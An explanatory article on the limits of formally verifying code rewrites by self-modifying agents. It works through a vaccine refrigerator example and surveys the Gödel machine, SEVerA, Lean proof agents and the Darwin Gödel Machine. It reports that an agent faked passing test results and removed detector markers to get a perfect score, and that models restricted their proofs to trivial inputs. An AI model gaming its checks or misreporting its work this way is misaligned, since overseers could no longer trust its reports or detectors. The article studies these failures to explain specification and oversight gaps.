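# Why verifying rewritten code against a formal specification does not guarantee preserved goals

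## What a proof about rewritten code says, and what it leaves out

A self-modifying agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and can replace parts of its own code. Designers might permit this because they expect the agent to find more efficient methods than they did. But eventually the agent will be running a program that no person wrote and perhaps no person has read. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs mathematically, offers a safeguard. The designers write a formal specification, a statement in a logical language of properties that the code must have, and keep it fixed. The agent can then replace its code with a new version (a rewrite) only if it supplies a proof that the new version meets the specification. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, follows a similar rule and rewrites itself only after finding a proof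 that the rewrite is worth making.

The goal is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down, while the specification is a written text. A proof shows that the code meets the specification, but the person deciding whether to run the rewrite wants to know whether it meets the goal.

### Why an agent would try to keep its goal

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable agent would be careful about changes to its goal even if no one told it to be. Suppose an agent predicts the future each action would lead to and picks the action whose future it ranks highest. It would evaluate replacing its goal in the same way, using the goal it has now. For example, a program that runs a vaccine refrigerator might rank futures by how much usable vaccine they contain, and consider a rewrite that would rank them only by the electricity bill. It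 predicts that the new version would leave the compressor off and the vaccine would spoil. That future ranks low under its current goal, so it rejects the rewrite. Omohundro expected most agents to protect their goals, but he allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that uses a large part of its resources just to store its goal.

Omohundro's argument explains why an agent would want to keep its goal, but not how it could tell which rewrites keep it. The goal in this argument is whatever the agent's current code pursues, so if the designers encoded something slightly different from what they meant, the agent has the same motive to preserve that mistake. Proving that the rewritten code meets a formal specification is one way to check a rewrite, and about the strictest that computer science has.

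### Precondition, program, postcondition

Much of the later work on such proofs uses a notation that Hoare introduced in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He wrote P {Q} R, where Q is a program and P and R are statements about the values of its variables. This means that if P, the precondition, is true before Q starts, then R, the postcondition, will be true when Q finishes.

His example divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 17 and y = 5, the remainder goes 17, 12, 7, 2 while the quotient goes 0, 1, 2, 3, and then the program stops. The postcondition is that r is smaller than y and that x = r + y × q, which here is 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. The precondition is "true", meaning that the inputs can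 be any non-negative whole numbers.

The proof covers all pairs of numbers at once, whereas a tester would try some pairs and, after enough successes, believe that the program always works. The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and stays true after each pass. Here the invariant is the equation x = r + y × q. At the start r equals x and q equals 0, so the equation holds. Each pass changes r to r − y and q to q + 1, and (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q, so the equation still holds after any number of passes. The loop stops only when y is larger than r, which is the other half of the postcondition.

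If y is 0, the program runs forever, because zero is never larger than r and subtracting it leaves r unchanged. The theorem is still true, because it describes the results only for runs that finish. Hoare points this out and says that the theorem expresses a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. Someone who took "proved correct" to mean "this program will divide any two numbers I give it" would have misread a valid proof.

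Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is whether it "accomplishes the intentions of its ...". His method applies only if someone can describe those intentions rigorously as statements about variables, and the proof begins after that description is written.

Hoare concluded that when a program needs changing, it is always valid to replace one of its parts with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. For instance, a programmer could replace slow repeated subtraction with long division without invalidating any proof that relied only on the postcondition. The agent that submits verified rewrites is applying this rule to itself. But "valid" here means only that whatever followed from the criterion before the swap still follows afterwards. Anything else that people liked about the old part may be lost. This hardly matters in the division example, because for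 any y above 0 the postcondition allows exactly one quotient and one remainder, but most specifications are less restrictive.

### The code, the specification and the world

Anyone who hears that a rewrite is "verified" can ask whether the code meets the specification, whether the specification states the goal, and whether the world matches the assumptions. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard account of how these matters fit together in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Requirements engineering is the discipline of working out what a system has to achieve before anyone builds it. Their formula, with W for the environment assumptions, is

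W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows logically from the statements on its left. R (a different R from Hoare's) is the requirement, which is the goal written as a condition on the world outside the machine. S is the specification. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, describes a specification as a property "intended to be directly implementable". W is the set of statements about the world that the argument assumes. Other authors use E, K or D for the same idea.

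Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the example of a lift. The customer's requirement, R, is that the car stops at the floor where somebody pressed the button. The controlling computer cannot directly control the car's position, but it can switch a motor and read a sensor in the shaft. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. Given these facts about the equipment, the specification, S, can require the computer to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, coasts for 8 inches, and stops 0.25 inch short. Jackson insists that R must follow from S and the stated assumptions about the environment, W, with no further knowledge of the environment. Since the argument relies on the car coasting for 8 inches, W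 must include that fact.

Suppose someone has proved that the lift's program meets S, and neither the program nor S changes afterwards. If the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches, it will stop 3.75 inches above the floor. If the brake is fine but the owner decides that a quarter of an inch is a tripping hazard and wants a tenth, the lift fails again, because R has changed. The proof still holds in both cases, because it shows only that the code meets S and doesn't depend on the coasting distance or on what the owner wants.

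Easterbrook's draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?* (2004) divides the work into four checks that fit the formula well. The first is whether the program, on a particular computer, satisfies S. The second is whether S satisfies the stated requirements if the stated assumptions hold. The third and fourth are whether engineers have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the world. Easterbrook notes that the first check is entirely objective, given a precise enough specification and full knowledge of the program and the computer, and that a machine might one day do it. The second can also be a matter of proof, once somebody has written S, W and R in a formal language. The last two compare a document with the actual goals or the actual world. They require validation, which means gathering evidence that a specification expresses the goal, and similar evidence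 about the assumptions.

The formula has a side condition. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) states that the specified system must be consistent with the assumptions. In ordinary logic a contradiction entails everything, so if W and S contradict each other, they entail both R and its negation. A valid derivation of R would then give no evidence that R is true.

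Zave and Jackson place nearly all of the difficulty in relating the specification S to the environment, rather than in relating the code to S, though this is a matter of emphasis. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) reports that they regard requirements engineering as complete when somebody has found suitable assumptions and a suitable specification. The rest, including proofs about code, is largely a technical matter of implementing S. Summarising the 1997 paper on her own site, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is not merely the most important thing but "the only thing". That is a slogan, and programming errors do kill people. Jackson cites relatively straightforward ones in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. But he also describes a second class of failure, in which the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification, yet the results may still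 be disastrous.

Writers on AI have adopted the same scheme. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies it to machine-learning systems and warns that even when the specification looks correct, a requirement may fail if the assumptions are incomplete, unrealistic or do not hold in practice. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg treat the goals of a future superhuman AI as a requirements problem. They argue that even a benevolent system could do serious harm if nobody can specify its objective precisely.

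### The refrigerator

An agent runs a clinic's vaccine refrigerator. The goal is for the clinic to have usable vaccine. The specification is that every vial in the refrigerator is between 2 and 8 °C at every minute. The environment assumptions are that heat leaking in through the walls and door adds between 0 and 0.5 °C a minute, and that the compressor removes 1.5 °C a minute while on. The calculation also treats the controller's reading, T, as the temperature of every vial.

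By Jackson's strict standard this specification is closer to a requirement, because it refers to vials, while the controller interacts only with a sensor and a switch. The proof about the code therefore has to include some of W, such as a figure for leakage, without which nobody could prove anything about temperature. The proof that accompanies a rewrite covers the step from the code to the temperature. A second step, from cold vials to usable vaccine, needs facts about vaccines and the clinic. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes how engineers chain such arguments, using what one step establishes as a premise for the next and adding assumptions along the way.

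The old code reads T once a minute. If T is at least 5 °C, it runs the compressor for the next minute. Otherwise it leaves the compressor off. To save electricity, the agent proposes a rewrite that changes only the threshold, from 5 °C to 7.5 °C. A warmer cabinet takes in less heat from the room, so the compressor has less to remove.

With the compressor off, T rises by 0 to 0.5 °C over the minute. With it on, leakage offsets part of the cooling, and T falls by 1.0 to 1.5 °C. These ranges are enough to work out where each version keeps the temperature once it has settled.

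| | Old code (5 °C) | Rewrite (7.5 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor off: T at the start of the minute | 3.5 to below 5.0 | 6.0 to below 7.5 |
| T one minute later | 3.5 to below 5.5 | 6.0 to below 8.0 |
| Compressor on: T at the start of the minute | 5.0 to below 5.5 | 7.5 to below 8.0 |
| T one minute later | 3.5 to below 4.5 | 6.0 to below 7.0 |

Under the old code, if the temperature is at least 3.5 °C and below 5.5 °C at the start of a minute, it is still in that range at the end, whichever way the compressor is set and however much heat leaks in. For the rewrite, the corresponding range is 6.0 to below 8.0 °C. Both ranges lie within the specification's range of 2 to 8 °C. The argument has the same form as the one about division, with "T is in the range" as the invariant and one minute of operation as one pass through the loop. This loop is meant to run indefinitely, and the argument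 still works because the specification applies to every pass rather than to a final result.

The proof must also cover the moment when the rewrite takes over a refrigerator that the old code has kept below 5.5 °C, which is colder than the rewrite's own range. A wider invariant covers this case, with the precondition that T is between 2 and 8 °C. If T is below 7.5, the rewrite leaves the compressor off, and T ends the minute no lower than it began and still below 8.0. If T is 7.5 or more, the compressor runs and T drops to somewhere from 6.0 to 7.0. Either way, T is still between 2 and 8 °C a minute later, so the handover is safe as the specification defines it. The old code also maintains this invariant.

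The same reasoning applies to thresholds other than 5 and 7.5. A threshold of t degrees keeps the settled temperature at or above t − 1.5 and below t + 0.5, which is between 2 and 8 for every t from 3.5 to 7.5. A program using any of these thresholds conforms to the specification, and the agent has proposed the highest. The agent can attach a certificate to the rewrite, with the proof, the specification, and the assumptions about leakage, compressor and sensor. A checker that accepts the old code under that specification and those assumptions must also accept the new code.

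## Finding out what was proved before a rewrite was accepted

People use "verified" to mean several different things when they talk about self-modifying systems. Someone reading a certificate can tell them apart by asking four questions: which parts of the agent may change, which parts stay fixed, what theorem permits the change, and which axioms the theorem depends on. For the refrigerator, only the threshold may change, and everything else stays fixed. The theorem is the invariant that keeps T between 2 and 8 °C, and the axioms are the certificate's assumptions about leakage, compressor and sensor. The answers vary more among published designs, and in some of them nobody has proved anything about the rewrite.

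### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that starts with two pieces of software. One acts on the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, a proof searcher, keeps generating pairs made up of a candidate program, called switchprog, and a proof. The designers supply a utility function u, which assigns a number to the state of the machine and its environment. A typical choice is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the machine's life ends at time T:

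u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, and r(t) is the reward that arrives as an input at time t.

The proof searcher derives theorems from axioms that the designers write before the machine starts. Schmidhuber sorts these axioms into six groups. The last column below shows what each group might contain if a Gödel machine ran the refrigerator. In this example, the machine earns one point for every minute the sensor reads between 2 and 8 °C and loses half a point for every minute the compressor runs.

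| Axioms | Content | For the refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | How the processor compares T with the threshold |
| Reward | What inputs and actions are worth or cost | +1 per minute in range, −0.5 per compressor minute |
| Environment | How inputs can depend on earlier outputs | How leakage and the compressor change the reading |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and statistics | The same as for any other task |
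| Initial state | What the memory holds at the start, including the original program | The threshold is 5 °C |
| Utility | The quantity to maximise | Expected total points over the machine's life |

None of the six groups of axioms contains the word "vaccine". The designers' wishes enter through the reward and utility axioms, and the other four groups could stay the same if the clinic wanted its vaccine frozen. The environment axioms still matter a great deal, because they determine which actions the machine expects to earn points.

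The machine acts on a proof only if the last line has a particular form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem. It refers to a bit in memory, switchbit, which is 1 if the machine switches to the new program at time t and 0 if it does not:

u(state at t with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t with switchbit = 0)

This means running switchprog has higher utility than continuing the present program, which would keep searching for alternatives. A routine checks whether the proof ends with such a line and whether enough time remains before t. If both are true, it sets the bit and hands control to switchprog.

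Suppose the refrigerator's old code runs the compressor for 12 minutes an hour and the rewrite with the 7.5 °C threshold runs it for 10. An hour is worth 60 − 6 = 54 points under the old code and 60 − 5 = 55 under the rewrite. If the machine can derive this from its axioms and also show that waiting for a better program would not yield a higher score, it switches to the rewrite.

Suppose the machine considers a threshold of 7.7 °C. This might save another 4 compressor minutes a day, gaining 2 points, but let the reading rise above 8 °C for one minute a day when somebody opens the door, losing 1 point. The machine could adopt this rewrite too. The specification that every vial stays between 2 and 8 °C rules it out, because 7.7 + 0.5 is 8.2. The target theorem only compares two expected totals, so it has no such limit. Schmidhuber allows other utility functions, including ones based on the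 worst case, so designers who could not tolerate a minute above 8 °C would have to choose u accordingly.

Switching as soon as a gain is provable looks short-sighted, because a better program might turn up the next day. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem answers this. It holds for any utility function that someone can write formally, provided that the axioms are consistent. Whenever the machine has proved a target theorem, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another program. The proof is short. The machine has only two options, and the value of leaving switchbit at 0 already includes everything that the searcher might find and run later. A proof that 1 beats 0 is therefore also a proof that switching beats waiting. Schmidhuber applies the same reasoning to later rewrites, since the utility of switching includes the effects of whatever the new program goes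 on to do to itself. (Whether a proof system can establish that its successor's proofs are trustworthy is a separate problem.)

"Globally optimal" is thus relative to u, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. If the axioms contradict each other, the machine can prove a target theorem for any program, however bad. If they are too weak, the machine ignores improvements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges this second limit but says humans face it too.

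Almost all of the machine's software may change, including the axioms, the proof searcher and u itself. Schmidhuber explains that the machine could not replace u with a bogus function that assigns enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove that the replacement is useful according to the present u. This turns Omohundro's argument into an acceptance rule and, like the argument, the rule does not protect anything that u leaves out. If nurses rely on a log of past temperatures but u gives no credit for keeping it, a rewrite that deletes the log to save a little computing can pass. Under Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which replaces > with ≥, the deletion would not even have to save any computing.

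The machine may also delete its proof searcher, along with most of its other software, in an environment where the most rewarding behaviour is to repeat one action as fast as possible. A short account in *2006* (2007), a history of AI, confirms that an optimal rewrite can destroy the proof searcher. The check that the first rewrite had to pass may therefore no longer exist for the second.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, show how a series of changes, each proved to raise an agent's utility, can destroy the guarantee that the agent will learn a task given enough data. Their agent adopts a change only if it can prove that the change raises utility immediately. In the damaging case, utility rewards a good fit to the data at hand, plus a bonus for having a richer set of models to choose from. Each enlargement of the set raises utility, so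 the proofs keep succeeding and the set grows without limit. Eventually no amount of data is guaranteed to be enough for the agent to learn a task it could have learned before. The guarantee survives exactly when some fixed bound limits the VC dimension of every set the agent can reach. The VC dimension measures a set's richness as the largest number of data points that its models can label in every possible way. The destructive example depends heavily on the bonus, and an agent that looked further ahead than the next change might avoid the problem.

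### Proving a constraint and measuring the rest

A full Gödel machine has to prove that a change is worthwhile overall. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires proof of much less. A language model called the planner writes agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user supplies a hard constraint, which is a precondition and postcondition in Hoare's sense, and a soft objective, which is an average score on a set of training examples. The system searches for the program with the highest score among those that provably satisfy the constraint on every valid input.

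These programs call language models, and nobody can prove much about what a language model will output. Banerjee and colleagues therefore put every call inside a wrapper. The wrapper requests an output from the model, runs a checker on it, and returns it if it passes. Otherwise, the wrapper sends the model a description of the failure and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, it runs a fallback, a simple program that contains no model and that Dafny has already verified. Every output the wrapper returns meets the condition, because it has either passed the checker or come from the verified fallback. The proof doesn't depend on the models' internal parameters, so the system can keep training the models for higher scores without a new proof.

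In one of the four tasks, the agent adds annotations such as loop invariants to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove the program correct. The hard constraint requires the output to be readable Dafny that differs from the input only in its annotations. The fallback returns the input unchanged, which satisfies the constraint but does not help the verifier prove the program correct. On the HumanEvalDafny benchmark, SEVerA's agents produced annotations that verified for 97.0% of the programs, compared with 86.9% for the best competing system. In another task, which turns word problems into mathematical expressions, the constraint covers only the form of the expression. SEVerA reached 66.0% accuracy on this task, compared with 44.7% for the best method that restricts the model's output during generation.

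The clearest example is an airline customer-service task in which the constraint is a set of company rules, such as who may have a refund. Unconstrained agents had broken rules of this kind in 68–76% of interactions. SEVerA's agent broke none and, using the small model Qwen3-8B, passed 52.6% of the tasks. The theorem guarantees only that the agent follows the rules. The pass rate was measured, and nearly half the tasks failed even though every action complied. The constraint applies to the agent's tool calls, so an agent that made none would presumably satisfy it too.

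The remaining task, fitting a formula to data, shows that the proofs depend on axioms the verifier does not check. One example uses noisy data from the function √(1.23x), and the constraint gives a known lower bound of x^0.8 for x up to 1 and √x beyond that. The verifier rejected a straight line and accepted a program that computes a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Training then settled on a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which are very close to the true values. To verify this program, Dafny relies on handwritten axioms about powers. According to one, if x is at most 1, raising it to a larger exponent never gives a larger result. As written, this axiom also covers negative numbers, and it is false for x = −1, because (−1)² is 1 and (−1)¹ is −1. The error does not affect this example, because the program returns 0 instead of raising a negative number to a power, and a contract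 restricting the power function to non-negative numbers would fix it. But Banerjee and colleagues place the correctness of axioms and library functions outside SEVerA's scope.

### Verified outputs from an unverified rewrite

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The agent can rewrite its working methods, its prompts, its tools and the code that guides further rewriting. It cannot edit the runtime, which checks the proofs, computes the scores and manages the benchmark.

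One self-modifying system uses Lean only to check the mathematical proofs its agents produce, and accepts rewrites without proving any theorem about the new code. A rewritten agent must run and return output in the right format to enter evaluation. The runtime then counts how many theorems the agent proves, and agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents of new versions.

The fixed runtime provides the protection. It rechecks each final proof regardless of whether the agent reports success. It rejects the Lean keywords that stand in for a missing proof, as well as commands that an agent could use to swap in a different theorem. It also runs the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of the workspace, and reverts or rejects changes to the runtime's own files.

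After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems not used in its development, compared with 12.7% for the original agent. The practice problems in this run became harder as the agents improved. With a fixed set, the best agent reached 32.0%. Progress was uneven because the system selected agents by their scores on practice problems. When the task is to prove a given theorem, a valid Lean proof is almost exactly what the designers want, so a fixed checker is mostly adequate. Few goals have a checker that good, and Lean cannot check whether a clinic's refrigerator has kept a vaccine usable.

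### Replacing the proof with tests

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement, arguing that for most changes to an AI system it is impossible in practice to prove a benefit. For example, an extra tool may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. Their system starts with a coding agent made of Python code around a fixed language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on coding tasks. Versions that still run and can still edit code go into the archive, even if they score worse than their parent, because they may lead to better versions. The agents cannot alter the procedure that maintains the archive and picks parents.

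After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing code repositories, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the language model used during development: the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. These scores are good evidence of a real improvement at coding, but they are averages over samples of tasks and guarantee nothing about any particular input.

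Zhang and colleagues also found that when its input grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and the result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, its output included passing results for six tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code record special markers at every real tool call. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. They then ran the system for 150 rounds, scoring each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks. Part of the score was for avoiding detected hallucinations, and the rest was for actually using tools.

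One variant scored 1.67 by partly solving the hallucination problem. Another, node 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the problem remained. Its new code no longer recorded the markers, so the detector stopped working, although the agent had been instructed not to change them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they found that such cases were more common when the code was visible.

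Whether a proof requirement would have kept node 114 out depends on the specification. Suppose the specification had been "the detector never reports a hallucination". Removing the markers helps satisfy it. If the agent also deleted any marker that appeared in the model's text, someone could prove the property for every input and every language model. The certificate would be valid even though the agent would still invent test results.

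A specification requiring every genuine tool call to record its markers would have excluded node 114. The proof would concern a few lines of ordinary code and would not depend on how the language model behaves. Moving those lines into a part the agent cannot edit, as Li and colleagues did with their scoring code, would have had the same effect without a proof. But an agent could keep the markers and still raise its score by, for instance, running a pointless command every turn to earn the points for using tools.

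The researchers actually wanted every tool result the agent reports to come from a real tool call. A wrapper like SEVerA's could enforce this wherever results appear in a fixed format. Enforcing this in free text is much harder, because a proof would need a formal definition of when an English sentence reports a tool result.

### Newer systems

Several later designs still rely on tests but use them differently. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score does not reliably predict how well its descendants will do, so they judge an agent by its descendants' scores. They show that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine's decisions. Their system has to estimate the measure from benchmark results, so a fault in the benchmark would carry over to the estimate.

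Other systems let more of the agent change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools at runtime. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in Hyperagents, even the procedure that produces modifications can be modified. Li and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve together with the agents because some tasks have no fixed right answer. Someone assessing a rewrite in that system would also have to check whether the standard of success has changed.

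*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the procedure for accepting rewrites, rather than about the rewrites themselves. A harness is the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. An agent that changes its harness in response to failures may get worse at tasks it used to do well. The procedure therefore uses a sample of users' tasks to estimate how much a candidate harness gains on tasks the old agent failed and how much its scores change on the other tasks. It accepts the candidate only if the gain exceeds the largest loss consistent with that change, with a margin for sampling error.

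For example, suppose the old agent fails on 30% of tasks, and the candidate's expected score on the other 70% changes by at most 0.05 on average. Losses on that 70% can lower the overall average by at most 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so gains on the failed tasks have to raise it by more than 0.035. Under the stated sampling conditions, the theorem limits the probability of accepting a candidate that is not a real improvement. The guaranteed gains add up over a series of rewrites.

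All of this is relative to a fixed scoring function and mix of tasks, with a deduction if the mix drifts. In the hallucination experiment, the scoring function gave node 114 a perfect score, and more careful statistics would only have confirmed it.

The table gives the answers for the five designs that differ most.

| Design | What may change | What stays fixed | What permits a change | What that depends on |
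|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine, Schmidhuber | Nearly all software, including the proof searcher, axioms and u | Reserved parts of the hardware state, such as the clock | A theorem that switching now has higher utility than continuing | Consistent axioms about hardware, rewards, environment, initial state, mathematics and utility |
| SEVerA, Banerjee and colleagues | Agent programs, prompts and the parameters of the models they call | Planner, verifier, checkers, hard constraint and scoring function | A theorem that every valid input gives an output meeting the constraint, then the best measured score | Hand-written axioms and descriptions of library functions |
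| Lean proof agents, Li and colleagues | Working methods, prompts, tools and the code that guides rewriting | Lean, the runtime and the rules for updating the benchmark | Basic tests, then the share of theorems proved; no theorem about the rewrite | The Lean checker, the runtime's protections and the choice of problems |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues | The agent's Python code | Language model, archive procedure and benchmark | Tests on samples of coding tasks; no theorem | The assumption that benchmark scores reflect the ability to code and to self-modify |
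| Acceptance rule for harnesses, Cai and colleagues | Prompts, code and tools | Language model and scoring function | A statistical test, with a theorem limiting the chance of a wrong acceptance | Representative samples of users' tasks and a scoring function that measures the right thing |

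## Checking the specification against the intended goal

The specification requires every vial in the refrigerator to be between 2 and 8 °C at every minute. Suppose the clinic also lets the agent accept or refuse deliveries, and the agent proposes a rewrite that refuses all of them. Once the nurses use up the vials already inside, the refrigerator contains no vial that could be too warm or too cold, so the specification still holds. The checker is therefore right to accept the rewrite, even though it leaves the clinic without vaccine.

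This rewrite is also easier to verify than one that accepts deliveries. A vial that arrives at 9 °C violates the specification as soon as it enters the refrigerator, so a program that accepts deliveries must either measure each vial or assume that the van was cold. Refusing every delivery makes both unnecessary. It also saves electricity, which the agent was trying to do, because the compressor can stay off once the refrigerator is empty.

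### Kinds of specification error

The specification is ∀v (F(v) → C(v)), which means that for every vial v, if v is in the refrigerator, then v is between 2 and 8 °C. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the formula is true when no vials are in the refrigerator. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The table lists vacuous truth with four other errors that let a program meet its specification but miss the goal. As before, W stands for the environment assumptions.

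| Error | Form | In the refrigerator | A program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The goal is A ∧ B, the specification is only A | No mention of expiry dates | Keeps expired vials cold |
| Vacuous truth | ∀v (F(v) → C(v)), and no v satisfies F | No requirement that there be any vials | Refuses every delivery |
| Proxy | The goal is G, the specification is M, and M can be true when G is false | Present temperature in place of potency | Accepts vials that spoiled in a hot van and have since cooled |
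| Restricted inputs | The goal covers every input in D, the proof only a smaller set D′ | The proof covers only days without a delivery | Switches the compressor off when a delivery arrives |
| Contradictory assumptions | W ⊢ false, so W ⊢ S for every S | Leakage is at most 0.5 °C a minute and also at least 0.6 °C | Any program at all |

The categories overlap. The missing requirement for stock is both an omission and a source of vacuous truth, and a proxy always omits something. Separating the categories is still useful because a method that finds one kind of error may miss another.

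A specification can also be too strict and exclude good programs. If the vaccine tolerates a minute at 9 °C, the refrigerator's specification is too strict about deliveries. Such strictness usually leads to a lost improvement rather than a spoiled vial. But it can also make a loophole elsewhere more attractive. Here, the simplest way to keep warm vials out is to refuse deliveries.

### Testing a specification with right and wrong outputs

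*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) takes its title from the task of turning what a user wants into formal statements that a machine can check. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], some users want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, and others want [1, 3, 4], without the number that appeared twice. No proof can settle which is right. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers.

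Users can often recognise a right or wrong result in a particular case, though, even if they could not write the general rule. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, built a measurement on this. Each test is a pair (i, o) of an input and its correct output. If φ(i, o) means that the specification accepts output o for input i, the two measures are:

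Soundness: φ(i, o) is true for every test (i, o)

Completeness = (altered outputs that φ rejects) / (all altered outputs tried)

A program makes the altered outputs through small changes to correct ones, such as dropping an element from a list or changing a number. A specification is unsound if it rejects a correct output and incomplete if it accepts an incorrect one. Designers can measure soundness and completeness without any code that implements the specification, so they can do both before an agent proposes its first rewrite.

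In the best-known case, GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", the highest of three grades. It has two conditions:

- Every element of the result is in both arrays.
- No element appears in the result twice.

For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5], and the specification accepts it. It rejects [6], because 6 is not in the second array, but it also accepts [4] and [5], which are each missing an element. The specification's completeness score was 0.6, where 1 would mean that it rejected every altered output. It also accepts the empty list, which has no elements that could break either condition. A program that returned the empty list for every pair of arrays could therefore be proved to meet the specification.

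Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the first condition fixes this error, so that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays. The result [4] now fails because 5 is missing. The reviewers of this two-line specification had overlooked the same error as in the refrigerator example.

Of 153 specifications in the collection, Lahiri could check 64 automatically. At least three of those rated "strong" were too weak. One, for a program that computes the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result. A program that added 1,000 to the right answer would pass. Three other specifications failed the soundness check because somebody had miscopied the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25. The tests are also a small formal statement of what the user wants, and they can be wrong too.

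Completeness is harder to trust as a measure, because a proper check would have to show that the specification rejects every wrong output, and there are usually infinitely many. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a tool that samples random outputs and then makes small changes to the correct one, on the grounds that wrong answers often resemble right ones. Another approach alters the program instead and counts how many faulty versions the specification rejects. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) compared that count with human judgement on 20 specifications written by language models. The annotators considered only 8 of them complete.

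Testing the specification on altered outputs would expose the refused deliveries. Removing vials one at a time from an acceptable refrigerator eventually leaves it empty, which the specification accepts and the clinic would not. But an alteration can change only what the formal description records. If it records only vials and temperatures, no alteration will produce an expired vial until someone thinks to add expiry dates.

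### Checking for empty and restricted proofs

Engineers can use vacuity checks to find some specification errors without knowing what the user wants. One check is to have the prover try to derive a falsehood, such as 0 = 1, from the assumptions. Success reveals a contradiction, but failure does not rule one out, because the prover may have missed it. Engineers can also replace the program with one that is plainly wrong and check that the proof fails, or find a concrete input that satisfies the precondition.

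These checks catch conditions that exclude nothing. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list has a length of at least 0, which is true of every list. In that paper, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote assertions with valid syntax 89% of the time, but scored only 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness. However, passing these checks is weak evidence that a specification is right. *BRIDGE* (2025), a study of specifications and code in Lean, used several of them along with manual review, and warns that they "do not eliminate false confidence".

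Language models sometimes restrict a proof to easy inputs when the full proof is difficult. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* using K, a framework for defining how each instruction of a programming language changes the program's state and proving statements about programs in that language. Their benchmark gives an agent a small program in a language whose operators have swapped meanings, so that a minus sign adds, for example. The agent must write a formal claim about what the program computes, and K must prove it.

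For a program with a loop, GPT-5.6 Luna twice produced a provable claim that covered only inputs of 0 or less. The benchmark rejected both claims because it also tests whether a claim covers a list of required inputs. In an earlier experiment, some agents had restricted the input so that the loop never ran. A proof under that restriction is valid and easy, but it doesn't cover the inputs that make the loop run.

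Written guidance from experts helped only sometimes. When its instructions included procedures for checking a claim's scope, Luna kept the full range of inputs for this program but restricted the inputs in the same way for another. Overall, Luna produced acceptable claims for 19 of 31 programs with the expert procedures and 15 without them, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so for 16 with them and 17 without. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

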